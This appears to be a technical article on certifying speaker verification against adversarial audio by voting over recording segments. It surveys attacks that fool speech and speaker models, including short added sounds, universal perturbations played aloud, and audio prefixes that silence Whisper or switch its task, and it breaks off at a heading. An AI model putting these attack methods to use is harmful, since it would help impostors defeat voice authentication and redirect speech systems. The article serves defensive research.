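# Certified robustness for audio and speaker verification by splitting recordings into segments

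## Speaker verification, adversarial audio and what a certificate promises

Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Banks and access-control systems use it to let people log in by voice. An attacker can defeat it with small, calculated changes to the audio. Most defences against such changes are supported only by experiments, but a few aim for proof. One way to get a proof is to cut the recording into non-overlapping segments, have a model judge each one separately, and take a vote. An attacker who can alter only a few segments can change only a few votes, so the decision cannot flip if the margin is large enough. A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set can flip the decision for a particular recording.

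Speaker verification checks a recording against a claimed identity and returns yes or no. Speaker identification needs no claim. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) defines it as assigning an unknown voice to one of several enrolled speakers. A proof about identification can use the gap between the winning speaker and the runner-up, but verification has only a threshold that the recording passes or fails.

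### One login, from enrolment to decision

Suppose a customer enrols her voice with a bank by recording a few phrases. In *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2024) use one, five or ten recordings per speaker and describe that range as common practice in biometrics.

The system first turns each recording into features, a more compact description of the sound. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) uses a typical method. It takes a 25-millisecond frame of audio every 10 milliseconds and computes the logarithm of the frame's energy in each of 80 frequency bands, spaced roughly according to how people perceive pitch. At 16,000 samples a second, a three-second phrase has 48,000 samples and yields 298 frames.

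A neural network then reads the frames and pools them over time into a single vector, the speaker embedding, which has the same length however long the phrase was. The network is trained so that embeddings of one person's recordings lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. This should also hold for people whose voices were not in the training data, so the bank does not have to retrain the network when a customer joins. The system averages the embeddings of the customer's enrolment recordings and stores the result as her template.

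Some months later a caller gives the customer's name. The system puts the new recording through the same steps, obtains an embedding e, and compares it with the template t by cosine similarity:

s = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

The score s is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the caller if s is at least a threshold τ. With τ at 0.5, it would accept a caller who scored 0.71 and reject one who scored 0.32 (these numbers are invented; a usable threshold depends on the model). *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) gives essentially the same rule for a standard system, which averages the enrolled embeddings, compares the caller's embedding with that average, and checks the score against τ.

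### Two kinds of error

A verification system can falsely accept an impostor or falsely reject the genuine speaker. Researchers measure how often each error occurs over a long list of trials, each a pair of recordings. The false acceptance rate is the share of different-speaker trials with s ≥ τ, and the false rejection rate is the share of same-speaker trials with s < τ. Raising the threshold τ lowers false acceptances and raises false rejections. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. It is the usual figure for comparing systems because it does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold.

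Yakovlev and Okhotnikov report an EER of 0.29% for their largest model on the original trial list of VoxCeleb1, a public benchmark of celebrity speech, and 0.99% on a harder list from the same data. On VOiCES, a set of recordings from a different source, the EER is 3.13%. They scored full-length test recordings, whereas *ReDimNet2+* (2026) evaluates on random four-second windows. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) notes that short utterances often give unreliable embeddings and raise error rates. A method that judges a recording piece by piece has this problem in each piece.

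No bank would run its system at the equal-error point, because letting a stranger into an account does more harm than making a customer repeat a phrase. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set rules for online identity systems in the United States, call for biometric systems to have a false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommend a false rejection rate under 5%. The false acceptance figure covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own biometric. It leaves out active impersonation, which the guidelines give as a reason not to trust such a rate by itself. The guidelines also state that voice "SHALL NOT be used" for biometric comparison, so a system bound by them cannot log people in by voice, even if it has a certificate.

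### Audio built to fool the model

Adversarial audio is a recording that someone has changed to alter the model's output. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the usual formulation for speech. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, made up of one small change per sample, to a clean recording x. A bound ‖δ‖ < ε keeps the perturbation small enough for the result to sound normal.

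An impostor with a copy of the bank's network can use it to work out how to alter his own recording. For each sample, he computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the similarity to the customer's template. He moves every sample a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. Each sample's change has little effect alone, but the changes to tens of thousands of samples all raise the score, which ordinary noise would almost never do. An attacker can also reverse the steps to lower a genuine customer's score until the system rejects her.

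Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, measured the damage this does. They set the threshold using 27,720 trials and attacked a separate set of 10,000. Before the attack, the system had a false acceptance rate of 2.24% and a false rejection rate of 2.56%. A five-step attack with the perturbation bounded at 5 on the paper's amplitude scale raised these to 71.83% and 74.92%. With a bound of 10, both were around 90%. The perturbations can be very faint. According to Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, the speech is often more than 30 decibels above the perturbation, so the perturbation has less than a thousandth of the speech's power. Attackers without a copy of the model can still craft perturbations on a substitute, or query the real system and use its outputs to estimate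 which changes help.

Replaying a stolen recording or cloning the customer's voice is a separate problem, called spoofing in the literature. A cloned voice is accepted because it resembles the customer's, while adversarial audio can be accepted even if it sounds nothing like the customer to a listener.

### Surviving the attacks so far, and covering every attack

Wu and colleagues also proposed a defence, which makes 50 noisy copies of the incoming recording, scores the copies and the original, and compares the average score with the threshold. They call this voting, although it averages scores. The idea is that an adversarial recording sits in a small region where the model makes mistakes, and random noise moves most copies out of it. At a noise setting of 60, the false acceptance rate under the attack described above fell from 71.83% to 4.63%, but the rejection rate for genuine, unattacked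 speakers rose from 2.56% to 4.95%.

The attacker in that test did not know about the noisy copies, so Wu and colleagues also tested one who did and who targeted the copies as well as the original. This attack needs much more computation, so they could use only five copies. The false acceptance rate was 13.29%, compared with 10.66% for the uninformed attacker facing the same five copies, and adjusting the audio for more than ten rounds made little further difference. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one family of attack with a fixed amount of computation. They do not rule out a stronger attack that averages over many more random copies or searches in some other way.

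The same holds for newer work with a wider range of tests. Bai and colleagues protect the verifier with a learned filter that mixes tailored noise into each recording, and they test it against attackers with full access to the model, attackers with none, and attackers who adapt to the filter. This is better testing practice, but the claim is still only that the filter held up against these attackers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provable robustness, describes how defences shown to work against known attacks have tended to be weakened later by attacks that are stronger or just better tuned.

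A certificate makes a different kind of claim. Write B(x) for the attack budget at x, the set of all recordings that the attacker is able to make out of x, and D for the system's decision. A certificate for x is a proof that

D(x′) = D(x) for every x′ in B(x).

Because the certificate covers every change within its stated limit, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented and attackers who know the whole system and have unlimited computing time. It applies to one recording at a time, so a system might certify one login and fail to certify the next. A failure to certify does not prove that the system can be fooled. Brau and colleagues stress that being hard to fool and being provably hard to fool are separate properties, because a model may resist every attack while offering no way to prove it.

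### Ten segments, two within reach

Proving something about every possible attack looks hopeless if the attacks have to be listed. A toy case shows how to avoid the list.

Suppose a speaker verification system splits a ten-second login recording into ten one-second segments. A base model votes to accept or reject the caller based on each segment alone, and the system accepts if more than half the votes are to accept. In this example, nine votes are to accept and one is to reject. An attacker can then replace any two segments with anything, including noise, silence or another person's speech. For a given pair of segments, with 16-bit samples at 16 kHz, the number of possible replacements has more than 154,000 digits. There is no need to search them, because the other eight segments are unchanged and so are their votes. At worst, the attacker turns two accept votes into rejections, which leaves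 seven accept votes out of ten, so the system still accepts the caller.

If the original vote had been seven to three, the same attacker could have made it five to five, leaving no majority for acceptance, so that acceptance cannot be certified. There may be no real sound that would flip both votes, but counting votes cannot prove that. Rejections can be certified in the same way. If an impostor's recording wins only one vote of ten, an attacker who controls two segments can raise that to at most three, and the system still rejects the caller.

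At login, the bank has only the recording it received, which an attacker may already have altered. The bank can still use the vote count to rule out tampering as the reason for acceptance. Suppose the received recording has nine accept votes and any tampering was confined to two segments. The original would differ by at most two votes, so it would have had at least seven and also been accepted.

The reasoning comes from outside audio. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) developed this kind of exact vote counting for images in which an attacker controls one patch. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) applied it to computer files. Its detector classifies non-overlapping chunks of a program, and the method certifies the verdict when the winning class leads by more votes than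 a patch of altered bytes could overturn. This is close to the login example, with bytes in place of audio samples.

No published work appears to have measured this construction on audio. Existing certificates for audio mostly use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and derives a guarantee from the results. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) applied it to transcription. Korzh and colleagues applied it to speaker identification, and knew of no earlier work on provable robustness for speaker recognition. Their proof uses the two enrolled speakers closest to the recording, and they state that it therefore cannot be applied to verification.

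### What the seven votes depend on

The budget has to match what the attacker can do. The toy case allowed unlimited damage to two segments and no change anywhere else. The attack that Wu and colleagues ran makes faint changes to samples across the whole recording, so it touches all ten segments. The nine-to-one vote might survive such an attack, but the count doesn't guarantee it.

The segments must also be independent, meaning that changing the samples in one segment must not change the result for any other. Splitting the waveform does not guarantee this by itself. Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, for example, normalise their features by subtracting a mean. If a system computed such a mean over the full ten seconds before splitting, a loud burst in one segment would shift the features of all the others. An attacker confined to two segments could then change ten votes, and the step from nine votes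 to seven would be false.

Even with both of these in place, the certificate concerns only whether the decision would change. Suppose the caller is the customer's sister, and her voice is close enough to be accepted in nine segments without tampering. The system accepts her, and the same count as before gives the bank a valid certificate for a false acceptance. A good clone of the customer's voice, used throughout the recording, would produce the same result. Brau and colleagues point out that, for certificates in general, a model that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. They add that no current method certifies correctness, because the model would need to have the true answer when it decides. The measure they use, certified robust accuracy, therefore counts a test example only if the decision is both certified and right.

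## Define which changes the attacker can make

The proof in the ten-segment login assumed that the attacker could alter only two segments. Counting votes cannot test that assumption, so the system's designer must choose the attack budget beforehand and justify it with facts about telephones, rooms and callers.

### Writing the budget down

Suppose a customer logs in by phone while a stranger stands nearby with a small loudspeaker. The attack budget might allow the stranger to add sound at any volume during one stretch of up to half a second, anywhere in a ten-second recording, while every sample outside that stretch stays the same. This budget specifies who makes the sound, how many bursts there are, how long and loud they can be, where they can fall and how they change the samples. Calculating k, the largest number of segments the attacker can affect, requires the number, length and position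 of the bursts.

In symbols, let x be a recording of n samples. The attacker picks at most b intervals, I₁ to I_b, each at most L samples long. The budget B(x) is the set of all recordings x′ of n samples for which

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside I₁ ∪ … ∪ I_b.

For the stranger, b is 1 and, at 16,000 samples a second, L is 8,000.

The number of bursts can matter more than their total length. In a ten-second recording split into one-second segments, a single 2.5-second burst touches at most four segments, but five half-second bursts can touch all ten if each straddles a boundary between segments. If the attacker's budget is defined only as "up to a quarter of the recording", nothing can be certified in this example.

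People who design attacks usually cap the volume, because a sound that listeners notice may give the attack away. Lan and colleagues list several ways to measure how noticeable a perturbation is, including its largest change to any sample, the ratio of speech power to perturbation power, and listening tests. The vote count needs no cap, because it already counts every vote from a changed segment as lost. A budget for replaced samples also covers sound added by the loudspeaker, because the resulting samples still have values that the recording format can hold, and replacement allows every such value.

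Insertions and removals don't fit this definition. An attacker who adds 0.64 seconds of noise to the start of a recording changes none of the original samples but moves each one 10,240 positions later. The two recordings then differ at almost every position, and every segment boundary falls at a different point in the speech. Removing even one sample shifts everything after it. Covering these shifts in a certificate takes extra work.

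Attack papers also state how much the attacker knows about the model, which a certificate can ignore. The budget should account for the route the sound takes, because that determines which samples the attacker can change. Lan and colleagues rank three routes from easiest to hardest for the attacker: feeding a file straight into the system, playing sound through the air, and sending it over the telephone network. An attacker who submits a file can set every sample in it, while one in the room can only add to what the microphone picks up. Echoes in the room make a short sound last longer, so L has to be longer than the burst that left the loudspeaker.

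### Attacks that touch a short stretch

A half-second sound can be enough to change a speaker recognition result. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) attacked a standard embedding network that identified ten enrolled speakers from 1.75-second recordings. They had full access to the network and prepared a half-second sound, resembling birdsong, for each of the 90 pairings of a real speaker with a different target speaker. They mixed the sounds into the recordings digitally, at start times one millisecond apart. The system named the target in 96.9% of attempts on average, and in 83.2% for the least successful pairing. In a smaller test, the success rate exceeded 90% for sounds longer than 0.2 seconds.

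The attack also worked when played aloud. One loudspeaker played the speech while another played the attack sound more quietly. The attack succeeded 82.7% and 92.4% of the time in two office arrangements and 92.9% of the time in a bedroom. In a car, it succeeded 96% of the time with the engine off or idling and 74% at 30 to 40 miles an hour, with 50 recordings in each condition. These speaker recognition figures all come from recorded speech, because the team tested live speakers only against a system that recognises spoken commands.

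Such a short sound works because a few corrupted frames can pull the whole pooled embedding towards another speaker. Voting by segment prevents this by limiting the sound's effect to the segments it overlaps. In a ten-second login with one-second segments, one half-second sound can change at most two votes, whatever it contains.

The comparison favours the defence, however, because half a second is 29% of a 1.75-second recording but only 5% of a ten-second one. The experiment does not show whether the same sound would work in the longer recording. If a system had to decide from 1.75 seconds, it might cut them into seven quarter-second segments, and the sound could touch three. A unanimous vote would still hold by four to three, but a vote of six to one could be overturned. The experiment also tested identification, where the attacker only needs the target to outscore nine other people, whereas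 verification would require the score to pass a threshold.

Other short attacks go in front of the speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) prepended a 0.64-second sound to recordings and fed them digitally to Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. The sound imitated the internal marker Whisper uses to end a transcript. All eight versions of Whisper tested returned an empty transcript for more than 97% of the recordings, and a random sound of the same length had no such effect. The attack failed mostly on longer speech. For one version, the recordings on which it failed normally produced 43 words, against 17 for the rest.

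In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) used a prefix to make Whisper translate French speech into English even though its operator had set it to transcribe. A quiet 0.64-second prefix succeeded about 43% of the time, and a louder one of the same length succeeded 62% of the time. A 5.12-second prefix with a still higher volume limit succeeded 98% of the time. *GhostPrefix* (2026) extends the approach to several other speech recogniser designs, using a single prefix that doesn't need to be aligned with the speech.

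These prefixes do not transfer directly to speaker verification, where the model writes no transcript and has no end marker to imitate. They still matter for voice login, because some systems run a speech recogniser alongside the speaker check to confirm that the caller said the right words. They are also a reason to take insertions seriously, because a budget limited to replaced samples would exclude even the shortest prefix.

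Partly faked recordings are harder to classify. In *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a large collection by swapping stretches of speech between genuine recordings and synthetic ones in the same speaker's voice. The recordings average about 3.4 seconds and equally represent ten levels of synthetic content, from small to large.

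Their labels follow the same rule as a segment budget, counting a piece as fake if any part of it is synthetic. By that rule, 38% of 20-millisecond pieces and 71% of 640-millisecond pieces in the evaluation set are fake. About a tenth of the files are entirely genuine, so the proportions within the faked files are higher. If segments are long enough to carry much information about a voice, a typical faked recording in this collection would contain more fake segments than a majority vote could tolerate, though a lightly faked one might not. The proportions reflect how the team assembled the collection and don't measure how much of a recording real fraudsters replace.

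*An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) introduced the first version of the collection and found that detectors trained on fully synthetic speech became much less reliable on partly synthetic speech. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later reached an equal error rate of 0.77% with a detector trained on partial fakes. That rate measures how well the detector separates faked from genuine recordings, not how often a speaker verifier would accept the fakes.

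### Attacks that cover the whole recording

Other perturbations last as long as the speech does. In *Real-Time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020) repeated a one-second pattern for the full length of each recording. They called the pattern universal because, for a given target speaker, it worked on other people's speech whatever the words. They had full access to the system they attacked, which identified one of 109 speakers. When they added the pattern digitally, the attack succeeded on average 83.8% of the time at the quietest setting and 99.95% at the loudest. In a simulated room, average success was 78% to 90% for patterns designed to account for room acoustics, and 1.3% for a loud pattern designed without them.

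Despite that last figure, later work on verification gives little support for relying on playback through air as a defence. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, assembled 628,000 attack recordings against eight speaker verification models, using three playback devices and three recording devices. When they simulated playback while preparing the attacks, success rose by 17.8 percentage points on average and stayed at 33.5% or more after real playback, a rate that would be quite useful to an attacker who can call back several times.

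Changes to the whole recording can also make a verification system reject the genuine speaker. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) altered recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe a phrase of their choosing, then checked whether the altered speech still matched its speaker. They set the threshold so that one impostor comparison in a thousand would pass. Every genuine speaker still matched when the chosen phrase was "yes" or "open the door", but only 44% to 75% did for the longest phrases, depending on the phrase and the verification model. The perturbation was also much stronger for some of the long phrases, so length may not be the only cause. The experiments were entirely digital, and the attack was not aimed at the verification models.

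In all these cases k equals the number of segments, so counting votes cannot certify anything. A guarantee against faint sound spread over a whole recording has to rely on a limit on that sound's volume.

The budget doesn't cover cloned or replayed voices at all. It limits changes to a recording x, but a fraudster who plays a stolen recording of the customer or types a sentence into a cloning program isn't changing an x. Limiting the perturbation's volume wouldn't help either, because there is no perturbation.

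Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, also say that existing certificates generally cannot verify robustness to synthetic speech. They instead evaluate the detector, the separate model that tells real speech from fake. They draw many samples from a speech generator, collect the detector's scores, and compute an upper bound on the probability that it takes a generated sample for real speech. The bound holds with high probability. It is useful for comparing detectors before deployment, but it describes a generator's typical output. A fraudster can produce a hundred clones and submit the best one, and a certificate of the kind used for the segment vote would have to cover that clone too.

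### Why would an impostor stop at two segments?

The main objection to using a segment budget for speaker verification is that someone who calls the bank and claims to be the customer supplies all ten segments himself. The vote, the model and the segment length do not limit him to changing two. If he can submit any recording, B(x) contains every possible recording, and a certificate can exist only if the system gives every recording the same answer. No method can certify a useful verifier against him, so a segment budget needs a reason from outside the model to assume that an attacker can change only part of the recording.

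Such a limit is most physically plausible for a bystander, who isn't holding the phone and can't erase what the customer says. But nothing forces him to keep his sound short. Li and colleagues point out that a nearby television or ceiling loudspeaker could play their attack sound periodically. Five plays in a ten-second login could reach every segment. *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) uses a repeating pattern that covers the whole signal, so the attacker doesn't need to time it. That attack targets systems that recognise keywords and requires only a loudspeaker within range of the device. A bystander might keep to one short burst to avoid drawing attention, but that is a guess about his behaviour.

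The bystander also poses a narrower threat. The customer on the phone is who she claims to be, so he can get her rejected but can't help an impostor into her account. (If the caller is his accomplice, the accomplice controls the recording anyway.) Shared devices are an exception, because a visitor might speak to a voice assistant while a television soundtrack plays a sound that makes the assistant mistake him for its owner. Li and colleagues mention hiding their sound in broadcast or online media, and in that case neither the visitor nor the broadcaster controls the full recording.

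The budget fits accidental noise better than it fits any attacker. A slammed door, a horn or a cough over one of the customer's words is usually short. A certificate covers any change within k segments, accidental or deliberate, so a bank could reasonably tell customers that one brief noise will not overturn a certified acceptance.

An attacker who splices synthetic speech into a genuine call has a reason to change little, because the customer's own speech is what gets the call accepted. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give the example of inserting a synthetic "not" to reverse the meaning of a sentence. So k may well be small, but the certificate then helps the attacker, because it guarantees that the altered recording gets the same decision as the original, which was accepted. Speaker verification is the wrong check for this fraud, and the bank would need to find the synthetic word or confirm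 the instruction in some other way.

An attacker on the line who only wants the customer rejected has no reason to limit his changes. If he can overwrite one second of a call, he can probably overwrite ten seconds of it.

An impostor can also splice in the other direction, adding snippets of the customer's real voice to speech that the system would otherwise reject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers might mix natural and synthetic speech in this way when they have little genuine audio. Two seconds of stolen speech can fill only two or three segments, but the impostor can paste it in five times, so a shortage of genuine audio doesn't limit k. The team's dataset never uses a stretch of speech twice in one recording, but an impostor has no reason to follow that rule. He could also use the two seconds to clone the customer's voice.

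The remaining candidate is a live challenge phrase, where the bank sends fresh text, such as random digits, for the caller to read aloud. This rules out playing an old recording unchanged. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on Practical Speaker Verification System Using Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, cite the Alipay and China Construction Bank apps as examples. They describe a system that checks for replayed audio, verifies the words and verifies the speaker. They attacked it by playing a perturbation on repeat from a laptop for as long as the impostor was reading the phrase in his own voice.

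The researchers prepared the perturbation with full access to the speaker model, whose equal error rate was 1.36%. In digital tests with 40 speakers, the attack passed the speaker check 98.65% of the time when the impostor and customer were the same gender and 96.40% when they were not. The researchers then tried it in a meeting room with three volunteers, 15 new sentences and a microphone 1.7 metres away. In the same-gender trials, every attempt passed the speaker check, while none did with ordinary noise of the same peak level. Errors in recognising the words rose only from 11.42% to 14.97%.

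The 100% figure comes from only a handful of people in one room and covers the speaker check alone. Only 67.7% of the recordings from the physical trials passed the replay detector, so a complete login would have failed more often. Even so, the experiment shows that a challenge phrase doesn't justify assuming a small k, because the caller has to say the required words but can play any other sound throughout. Voice cloning also weakens the challenge. Kushnir and colleagues describe cloning systems as able to speak arbitrary text in the target's voice, so one that runs fast enough could read out the phrase.

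### Which attacks the budget could cover

These studies are laboratory experiments and contain no data on fraud against working systems, so they can't be used to estimate what percentage of real attacks alter a given amount of the recording. To estimate that, a bank would have to sort its own fraud cases by how much of each recording the attacker altered.

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 give no example of an impostor getting past a speaker verifier by altering only a few segments, and a good deal of evidence that an impostor can alter all of them. The attacks that Wang and colleagues collected against verifiers cover the whole recording, as do the perturbations that Dar and colleagues used. Kushnir and colleagues deal mainly with synthetic speech, which replaces the whole recording. The attack in *GhostPrefix* is limited to one inserted stretch, but it targets speech recognition rather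 than speaker verification.

A segment budget is therefore defensible for brief interference with a genuine login, and perhaps for short sounds from a TV or radio near a shared device. A bank should not present it as protection against impostors. Stopping them requires a different defence, such as a spoofing detector, a limit on faint noise or a second factor like a code.

The table applies this to a ten-second recording cut into ten one-second segments. A unanimous vote to accept survives changes to up to four segments, and a nine-to-one vote survives changes to up to three, so "well below half" means two or three in practice. The answers in the last column are illustrative calculations or judgments. The success rates were measured on various undefended systems, none of which used a segment vote.

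| Attack | Target | Stretch altered | Setting and measured success | Can k be well below half the segments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short added sound (Li and colleagues) | Identification of 10 speakers | 0.5 s within 1.75 s | Digital 96.9%; indoors 82.7–92.9%; in a car 74–96% | Yes for one sound, which touches at most two segments; no if it repeats every two seconds |
| Prefix that silences Whisper (Raina and colleagues) | Speech recognition | 0.64 s inserted at the start | Digital, over 97% | Only if the certificate allows for insertions |
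| Prefix that switches Whisper's task (Raina and Gales) | Speech recognition | 0.64 s or 5.12 s inserted at the start | Digital, about 43–98% | As above for 0.64 s; no for 5.12 s, which would fill over half the recording |
| Partly faked speech (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Detectors of fake speech | Small to large shares of about 3.4 s | Digital; the study measured detection, with an equal error rate of 0.77% | Only for lightly faked recordings, where the certificate may favour the fraudster |
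| Repeated universal pattern (Xie and colleagues) | Identification of 109 speakers | Everything | Digital 83.8–99.95%; simulated room 78–90% | No |
| Continuous sound from a bystander (Fakih and colleagues) | Keyword recognition | Everything | Designed for playback over the air; no rate for speaker verification | No |
| Sound played while the impostor reads a phrase (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues) | Speaker verification | Everything | Digital 96–99%; 100% in a small test over the air | No |
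| Perturbed speech played aloud (Wang and colleagues) | Speaker verification, eight models | Everything | At least 33.5% after playback | No |
| Perturbation that disturbs the genuine speaker's match (Dar and colleagues) | Speech recognition, with harm to verification | Everything | Digital; 44–75% of genuine speakers still matched for the longest phrases | No |
| Cloned or replayed voice | Speaker verification | Everything | No acceptance rate in the studies above | No |

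## Split the recording and compute the certificate

Once a bank has decided how many bursts an attacker can make and how long each can last, it can compute the certificate by counting votes. The method comes from work on images and needs few changes for sound. The audio figures below are illustrative calculations, while the image and malware figures come from experiments.

### Counting every view of an image

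In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi considered an attacker who can change every pixel inside one square patch, such as a sticker on a stop sign, but none outside it. Their earlier defence, built for scattered pixel changes, gave a classifier a few random pixels, repeated this many times and took the most common answer. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the defence gave its largest typical guarantees when the classifier received 45 of the 784 pixels. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose those 45, so the defence could only use a sample to estimate how often each answer would occur.

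Because a patch is a solid square, Levine and Feizi switched to solid regions. Their block smoothing keeps one square block of the image and blanks out the rest, while band smoothing keeps a strip of neighbouring columns or rows. A solid region is less likely to include part of the patch than the same number of scattered pixels. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include at least one attacked pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 × 2 block does so 25% of the time.

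There are also far fewer solid regions to check. An image w pixels wide has only w vertical strips of a given width, one starting at each column, if strips that run off the right edge continue from the left. The classifier can judge every strip, so the vote count is exact, which is why the method's name includes "derandomized".

Let each strip be s pixels wide and the patch m pixels wide. A strip overlaps the patch if it starts at one of the patch's m columns or at one of the s − 1 columns before it, so the patch touches m + s − 1 strips. Write n_c(x) for the number of strips of image x that get a vote for class c. Levine and Feizi's theorem for vertical strips is that class c wins for every image that differs from x only inside one m × m patch, provided that

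n_c(x) ≥ n_c′(x) + 1[c > c′] + 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c′.

The term 1[c > c′] equals 1 if c has the higher class number and 0 otherwise. The lower-numbered class wins ties, so a higher-numbered class needs this extra vote to be safe.

The theorem holds because strips that miss the patch contain the same pixels before and after the attack, so their votes stay the same. No class can therefore gain or lose more than m + s − 1 votes. At worst, the leader loses that many and a rival gains that many, which shrinks the lead by 2(m + s − 1), and the theorem requires a lead at least that large. The same argument works for blocks, with (m + s − 1)² in place of m + s − 1. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to any neural network.

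On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi used strips four pixels wide against a patch five pixels wide. The patch touches eight of the 32 strips, so the winning class must lead by 16 votes for the prediction to be certified. Their system reached 83.82% accuracy and 57.58% certified accuracy, which is the share of test images where the correct class won by a large enough lead. The best earlier certified defence reached 47.8% and 30.3%. That defence did better than the strips on MNIST, where it certified 60.4% of images against their 52.44%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the strips gave 44.6% accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy for a patch 42 pixels wide.

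Part of the gain comes from exact counting. When Levine and Feizi sampled strips at random instead of using all of them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about seven percentage points lower. Using every strip takes 32 model runs per image, while their earlier random method took 10,000 to 100,000.

The classifier could also abstain when a strip showed nothing useful. This made little difference on photographs, but on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, it raised certified accuracy in validation from 22.20% to 53.22%. The obvious equivalent in audio is a silent stretch of a recording, where a base model that couldn't abstain would have to vote without useful evidence.

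### From image strips to chunks of a file

For program files, Gibert, Le and colleagues replace the overlapping strips with separate chunks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. They train the base classifier on one randomly placed chunk from each file. To classify a new file, they split it into consecutive chunks of z bytes from the first byte, pad the last chunk if needed, and classify each chunk separately. Each run takes little compute because the rest of the file is left out of the input rather than blanked out.

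They then count the votes for "malicious" and "benign". An altered patch of p bytes can touch at most Δ = ⌈p/z⌉ + 1 chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the malicious votes lead by at least 2Δ, no such patch can change the verdict. Ties count as malicious, so a benign verdict needs a lead of at least 2Δ + 1 for the same guarantee.

The team tested this on about 77,000 programs of up to one megabyte. With 512-byte chunks and MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, the vote classified 96.06% of test files correctly, compared with 96.96% for the same network reading whole files. Certified accuracy was 95.36% for a patch covering 1% of the file, 93.49% for 10% and 80.46% for 30%. It fell to 40.26% at 45% and to zero at 50%, because an attacker who controls half the chunks can overturn even a unanimous vote.

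Larger chunks lowered certified accuracy, which was 25.34% with 4,096-byte chunks at the 45% patch size. Small files produce very few votes when chunks are this large. A 10,000-byte file has only three chunks, so a patch that spans two of them can reverse the verdict.

In *DRSM*, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2024) fixed the number of windows instead of their size. They padded or trimmed every file to two megabytes and cut it into four to 24 windows. The table gives their test results for an attacker who can alter two windows.

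| Windows per file | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.18% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 97.79% | 40.85% |
| 12 | 95.88% | 46.21% |
| 16 | 93.3% | 49.17% |
| 20 | 91.15% | 52.68% |
| 24 | 90.24% | 53.97% |

More windows allow a larger lead in the vote, but each one holds less evidence, so ordinary accuracy falls. The tie rule explains part of the poor result for four windows. An attacker who controls two of them can turn a unanimous vote into a tie, and Saha and colleagues also count ties as malware. The attacker can therefore change a unanimous benign verdict but not a unanimous malware verdict, so all the files that the four-window system certified must have been malware.

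These certified accuracies are much lower than the ones Gibert and colleagues report for patches of 10% or 20% of a file. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but the fixed length probably contributes to the gap. A 200-kilobyte program fills about three of 24 windows, and the rest contain padding. For a voice login, it would be safer to split only the actual audio, without padding, and let the number of votes vary with the length of the call.

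### A half-second burst in a twenty-second recording

Suppose a customer's login recording lasts 20 seconds at 16,000 samples a second, or 320,000 samples in total. The bank splits it into ten two-second segments of s = 32,000 samples each. (Here s is the segment length, not the similarity score from the first section.) An attacker can replace one burst of m consecutive samples with any values.

He reaches the most segments by starting on the last sample of one. That uses up one sample of the burst, and the other m − 1 run on into ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ further segments. Starting earlier doesn't help. If the first segment takes a samples of the burst, the remainder reaches ⌈(m − a)/s⌉ more, which is largest when a is 1. So the most segments he can touch is

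k = ⌈(m − 1)/s⌉ + 1,

or the total number of segments if that is smaller.

A half-second burst has 8,000 samples, so k = ⌈7,999/32,000⌉ + 1 = 2. A two-second burst also gives k = 2, and k doesn't reach 3 until the burst has 32,002 samples. So for a single burst, the bank gains nothing by assuming it lasts half a second rather than two.

Both malware papers use ⌈m/s⌉ + 1 instead. The two formulas agree unless m − 1 is a multiple of s. For a burst of 32,001 samples, the malware formula gives three segments when the true maximum is two. This overestimate is safe because the bank would demand a larger lead than it needs.

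The formula counts waveform samples, and counting feature frames instead could give a different number. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026) recommends that any audio certificate state whether it covers changes to the waveform or to the features computed from it, because robustness to one does not establish the same robustness to the other.

### Why the lead must exceed 2k

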